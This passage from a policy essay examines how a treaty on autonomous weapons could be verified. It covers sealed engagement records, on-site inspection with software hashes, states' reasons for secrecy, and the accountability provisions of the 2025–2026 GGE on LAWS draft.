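A record of each engagement leaves out the proposals that operators rejected, which is the worst gap for measuring drift. In the earlier case, an update halved the share of wrong proposals while operators went from catching 80% of them to catching 60%. The unit's records would have contained 8 wrong engagements among 920 at approval and 8 among 939 after the change. A treaty body that opened every record would find almost no difference, although the operators were missing twice as large a share of the errors. To make a limit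 on the rejection rate checkable, the army would have to seal records of every proposal and every simulator test, not only the attacks.

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose supplementing the records with routine on-site inspections wherever states develop, test, make, store or use remotely operated and nearly autonomous weapons. They expect national intelligence to reveal any violation large enough to be a serious strategic threat. They argue that these measures together would make cheating too risky to be worth its "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits".

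Secure records are less likely to deter violations in a war in which jamming brings down drones every day. A mode that lets a drone finish its attack without a link has an immediate benefit there, and a government that fears defeat may not worry much about an inquiry two years later. The records would probably deter better in smaller conflicts and in peacetime, when a government has more to lose from exposure. They would also help an army that has obeyed the rules prove it, which *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) presents as a main purpose of secure records.

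### Leaving the checks to states

Governments have serious reasons to keep outsiders away from such records. A recording of one attack can reveal the camera's range, how long the unit takes to decide and which vehicles the recogniser misidentifies. An enemy who learned that the recogniser mistakes a certain lorry for a rocket launcher could park such lorries beside a hospital. An international body with files from many armies would also attract spies.

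Figures from different armed forces are also hard to compare. A navy that fires its guns at missiles twice a year can't produce the same statistics as a drone unit with thousands of proposals, and an error rate measured over desert is a poor guide to the rate over villages. Publishing the figures side by side might penalise honest states, because a state that looks hard for wrong engagements and reports 1% would appear worse than a neighbour that hardly looks and reports none.

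These arguments justify withholding some information, but not all of it. Sealed deposits reveal no pictures, and inspectors could view an opened record on the army's premises without taking a copy. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets an inspected state cover sensitive equipment and remove unrelated papers during some inspections. To avoid misleading comparisons, each state could report whether its units stayed within their own approved limits, how often it suspended a unit, and who outside the armed forces confirmed this.

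The reason to share at least that much is that a military's checks on itself can't reassure anyone else. A government that suspects its rival has switched off the approval step has a reason to switch off its own. A credible record would weaken that reason, even if it came a month late.

On-site inspection would add less for drones than for larger and rarer weapons. An inspector could choose a drone at random, withhold approval and see whether it attacks a dummy target. But this would test only that drone with the software installed that day, and the army could load another version the next morning. Comparing a hash of the installed software with a hash of the approved version would reveal an undeclared update without exposing the code, as long as the army couldn't fake the reading.

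A treaty might contain no verification. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University analysed 128 arms control treaties concluded between 1817 and 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. At the other end of its scale, an independent body verifies compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. A treaty on autonomous weapons without inspectors would therefore seem fairly ordinary, but we can't tell from this finding whether states would obey it.

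### What the GGE's text would add

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS leaves checking almost entirely to each state. Under the draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States must ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of command, and take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations. They must also have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may have violated IHL.

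The investigation clause would help where an army has no procedure. If an autonomous drone hit a bus, the state would have to find out why and couldn't just blame the software. But the clause applies only after an incident. If a unit's operators had stopped checking, no investigation would be required until somebody connected a particular strike with a possible violation. The draft also doesn't say who must receive the report, so an officer could investigate his own command and send the result to his superior. The only exchange between states it mentions is voluntary and covers how they conduct legal reviews, not what the reviews find.

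Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in March on this part of the draft, argued that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. For example, an investigation might trace a wrong engagement to an operator who had 24 seconds and five drones. The log may show that he clicked, but the officer who gave him five drones made the more important decision. Investigators would therefore need the staffing orders and approval papers as well as the record of the attack.

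On 3 September 2026, the chair told delegates that he had amended two paragraphs near the end of the text to reflect states' varying obligations under IHL, according to a United Nations transcript. He had cut one of them to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". He didn't name it, but it was probably the investigation clause, which stood at the end of the December draft. When he presented the adopted report the following week, he still listed measures on responsibility and accountability, also according to a United Nations transcript. The final text therefore seems to keep the principle, perhaps with fewer instructions on how to carry it out.

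Human Rights Watch reported that the July draft's traceability requirement was dropped, which may matter more for investigators. Without that requirement, a state can have an investigation procedure and still buy a weapon that keeps no log for investigators to examine. The clause would be effective only if the state's own procurement rules required such a log.

According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye also said before the adoption that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. That would rule out inspections of code, but not necessarily sealed records, which can show that a person approved an attack without revealing how the software found the target.

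No treaty body exists to receive such seals, and none is likely soon, because the CCW's members are still talking. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reported that they have only extended those talks to 2028. Meanwhile, two allies that fly the same drone could each deposit their seals with the other and, after a disputed strike, open the record in front of the other's officers.
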